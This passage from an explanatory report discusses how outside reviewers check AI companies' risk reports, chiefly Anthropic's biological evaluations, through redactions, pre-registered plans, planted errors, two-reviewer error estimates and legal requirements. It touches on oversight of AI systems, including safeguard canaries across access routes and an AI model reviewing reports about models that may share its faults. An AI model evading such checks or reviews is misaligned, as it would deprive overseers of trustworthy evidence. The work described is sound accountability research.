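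METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests supported it and nobody had reported the model automating a major field of research. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report. The faulty argument still matters because Anthropic could reuse it for a more capable model.

METR had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the earlier sabotage report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR's updated review of the February section did not judge whether Anthropic should have left out the non-public evidence, which Anthropic had not formally redacted. A rule about redactions does not cover facts that a company never puts in a report. An unredacted copy of the February report would presumably not have revealed the gap on the contractor platforms either, because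 the people who wrote it had not considered those platforms.

### What changed in October 2026

Outside reviewers then gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

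METR did one last review under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept its conclusions.

The new terms gave METR more evidence, but readers saw little of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe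 without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

METR's access also showed how a public summary can differ from the private text. The public version of the August report said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought they might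 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A biological summary could mislead in the same way. "The model does not meet the threshold" could describe a model far below the threshold or just short of it. Reviewers who have seen the private estimate can tell the public which is true without disclosing dangerous biology.

### SecureBio's review of the biology

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped reanalyze Active Site's laboratory trial, has reviewed the biological evidence behind one of Anthropic's risk reports and published its conclusions. In its October announcement, Anthropic named SecureBio as one of its continuing evaluators but described employee-like access only for METR.

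SecureBio has biological expertise that a general AI evaluator may lack, but it also has a stake in one of the main tests, its own Virology Capabilities Test. Epoch AI found that this test was among the three biological question sets that AI companies used most. When SecureBio reviews a report that relies on the test, it understands the scores better than almost anyone, but its staff may be poorly placed to notice if good answers to such questions are weaker evidence of laboratory ability than they believe. Anthropic could add a reviewer who has trained beginners in a laboratory and had no part in writing the test.

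### A reporting standard and a plan fixed in advance

Many errors would be easier to find if companies reported their tests in full. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, lists what a developer should report about a chemical or biological test:

- the threat the test relates to, and what score would be worrying
- the number of questions and how the company grades the answers
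- which version of the model it tested, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers
- the model's score and the uncertainty in it
- how well people did on the same test, and who they were
- what the company concluded, and what result would have changed its mind

Almost none of this would help an attacker. Readers of such a report on Anthropic's planning trial could have seen whether any model could reach the warning level. A company could show any sensitive answers to a reviewer and publish the rest. But the first version of STREAM mainly covers question sets, not laboratory trials or conversations with expert testers. A company can also fill in every item and still get a number wrong.

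Even with complete reporting, a company can still choose its measure of success after seeing the results. It can prevent this by fixing the measure beforehand in a written analysis plan, as Active Site's researchers did. The plan states how many people will take part, how graders will score them, which result counts most, and what the company will do if the result passes a given level. The company gives a copy to a reviewer or publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but it would no longer match if the plan were changed. After the test, the reviewer compares the analysis with the plan and asks about any differences.

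Suppose a trial measures five independent outcomes, there is a real effect on every one, and the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect. The chance that at least one outcome shows no significant effect is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A company that wanted a reassuring answer could often find one by choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results.

The plan should also include the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, between its first two risk reports. It said the new wording better described the threat, which may be true. But readers could judge the effect of the change only if the company compared the same results against both versions.

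### Planted errors and repeated tests

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some for them to find. Someone outside the review team inserts errors into a copy of the report and keeps a sealed list of them, so that the company can remove the errors afterwards. Suppose the reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors, along with 9 real ones. If they notice real errors as often as planted ones, they have found 60 percent of the real errors. The report then contained about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real errors, of which about 6 remain.

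The result depends on planting realistic mistakes. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the genuine ones, and reviewers caught only 30 percent of the genuine ones, then the nine they found came from a total of 30, and 21 remain. It is easy to plant a wrong digit in a table but much harder to plant a realistic faulty assumption.

The same idea works for safeguards. Through every route people use to reach a model, staff can send harmless, specially marked messages that the filters should flag. If no alarm arrives from one route, the filters or the logging may be off. This test would have exposed the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but only if the testers had known to include them. Testers should therefore compile the list of routes from records of where the model runs, since a list made from memory may omit the same system that the report omitted.

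A second evaluator can also repeat the original work. Grading the saved answers again takes the least work and can catch counting mistakes like the one in Anthropic's survey. Rerunning the test on the same version of the model takes more work and shows whether another team can get better performance from the model. To discover that a test measures the wrong thing, the evaluator needs a different test of the same ability, as Los Alamos needed a different instrument to expose the error in Livermore's X-ray laser measurements. In each case, the second team should record its result before learning the first team's.

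### Estimating the errors nobody found

Evaluators can also estimate how many errors two reviewers of the same report both missed by comparing the errors each one found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Suppose two reviewers check a report without consulting each other. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors in the report, the total is about 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

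This estimate assumes that neither reviewer influenced the other, that all the errors are about equally easy to find, and that everything on the lists is a real error. Because the numbers are small, chance can also change the estimate. It would be 24 if the reviewers had found 5 errors in common, and about 17 if they had found 7.

A blind spot shared by both reviewers makes the estimate too low, and they can't tell from their lists. If the report contains 10 more errors that neither reviewer can detect, the lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 20. The true total is 30, and 14 errors remain undetected instead of 4.

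Milder differences in difficulty can distort the estimate nearly as much. Suppose a report has 10 obvious errors, which each of two reviewers notices 90 percent of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each notices 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 9 + 2 = 11 errors, and 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3 of these are found by both. The formula gives an estimated total of 11 × 11 ÷ 8.3, or about 15. Together the reviewers have found about 14, so they would conclude that about one error remains, when there are about 16.

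The estimate of remaining errors can also be too high. Two reviewers seldom make the same false objection, so false objections lengthen their lists without adding to the overlap. Reviewers with different training, such as a virologist and a statistician, may also have few findings in common. Pairing them is a good way to find errors, but a poor way to estimate how many remain.

Anthropic's policy allows the company to give different sections to different reviewers. This makes good use of specialists, but the formula divides by the number of errors that both reviewers find, which is zero if they read different sections. To use the formula, Anthropic would have to send the biological section to at least two reviewers.

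Anthropic has also tried using an AI model as a reviewer. According to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft August report misrepresented or hid anything. In a review produced after 24 minutes, the model described the section it examined as candid but judged one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report.

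An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than a person could in the same time, and the material doesn't have to be sent to another organization. But the AI reviewer may share faults with the models whose risks it is assessing, and it acknowledged this conflict in its review. Two copies of the same model would be especially unsuitable for the two-reviewer estimate because they would tend to miss the same things.

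### Secrets with an end date

Some evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable only for a time, so a company could record when the reason for each redaction will end. It could publish test questions once it retires the test, and describe a weak safeguard once it has fixed the weakness. Details that would help someone build a weapon might never become safe to publish. When it redacts a passage, the company could also publish a hash of the original text, so that readers could later confirm that the text had not changed.

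Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose each redaction but not to set an end date for it. The 25-year limit that normally applies to classified American documents would be little use here because companies replace their models within months. A delay of a year or two would still let other scientists learn whether the original judgment was sound and whether the reviewers were right to approve it.

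### Employees and government testers

Many errors are easier for insiders to see. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the scaling officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Roy Woodruff, by contrast, had to take his objections about the X-ray laser to the director who was holding them back.

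But the channel is for reports that someone has broken the policy. A scientist who thinks a biological score is wrong, even though everyone followed the rules, may not know whether the channel covers that concern. The policy covers Anthropic's staff, while most people on the contractor platforms worked through outside vendors. The outside tip about unauthorized access on those platforms is a good reason to open the channel to contractors too.

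Government testers with security clearances can compare a company's results with secret intelligence about attackers, which private reviewers usually can't do. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the biological and other abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses that the two institutes had found in its safeguards and that the company had then worked to fix.

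These tests depended on voluntary agreements, and the public accounts of them are much shorter than METR's reviews. Government involvement can also add classification to company confidentiality. If an institute judges a model against classified intelligence, the company's scientists and outside critics may be unable to check the comparison.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, explains how companies can comply. Under the code, signatories must always assess chemical and biological risks, among others, and are expected to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown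 to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and can't find qualified evaluators.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. But officials must protect trade secrets, so they could find an error and have it corrected without the public knowing.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must state how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets and dangerous information if they explain the general reason and keep the full text for five years, so investigators can examine it later. The law also bans materially false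 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on such risks when they report a serious danger, but it doesn't cover most contractors.

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may begin before anyone has settled what they should check.

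| Rules | Outside review of biological risk | Penalty for breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Mandatory only for significantly redacted reports on models past the AI research threshold | None; the policy is voluntary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Expected under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
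| California's SB 53 | Not required, but companies must disclose any they used | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Outside auditors by the end of 2026, with no specific rule for biology | None; the commitments are voluntary |

### Leaks, cost, independence and speed

Each organization that receives confidential evidence gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

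Reviewers of biological evaluations can do much of their work without the most dangerous material. They can check sample sizes, scoring rules and statistics from ordinary records, then read a few sensitive conversations on the AI company's own computers. This is safer than sending complete files to several organizations, but it lets the company see what the reviewers examine.

Permanent evaluators are expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. Smaller developers could not afford anything similar, but they could start with planted errors, a published hash and a second reader for the biological section, which would cost very little by comparison.

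Paying for an evaluation also gives a company influence over it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and acknowledges that money from a common pool or from governments would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint group to help Accenture's clients use Claude. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about the independence of AI evaluators and the state of their science.

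An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays pollution auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of payment, but AI companies could copy the whole arrangement. Biological risk is harder to measure than a factory's emissions, however.

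Even an unpaid reviewer may soften criticism to keep getting access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She is writing about the danger of losing control of AI, and biological reviewers would have to withhold more, but they could still publish how they chose their evidence, whom they interviewed and where they disagreed. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, so redactions meant to deny rivals an advantage can also keep useful safety methods from them.

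Reviews can also arrive too late. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after its release, and the second appeared nearly four months after July 15, the date the report covered. Anthropic's 30-day target would be faster, but Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each new model. If a model is released just after one report's cutoff date, the next report could be about seven months away. Anthropic must publish its own analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the policy does not require outsiders to review that analysis.

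Reviewers could save time by examining a company's tests once and then checking only what has changed. A reviewer who already knows the tests might find a wrong total or a missing comparison group within days, though nobody could repeat an eight-week laboratory trial that quickly. For a model far below any biological threshold, reviewers' comments can probably wait until after release. If the company's own results put a model close to a threshold, it would be safer to finish the review before release, because a later correction can't undo the help people have already received from the model.
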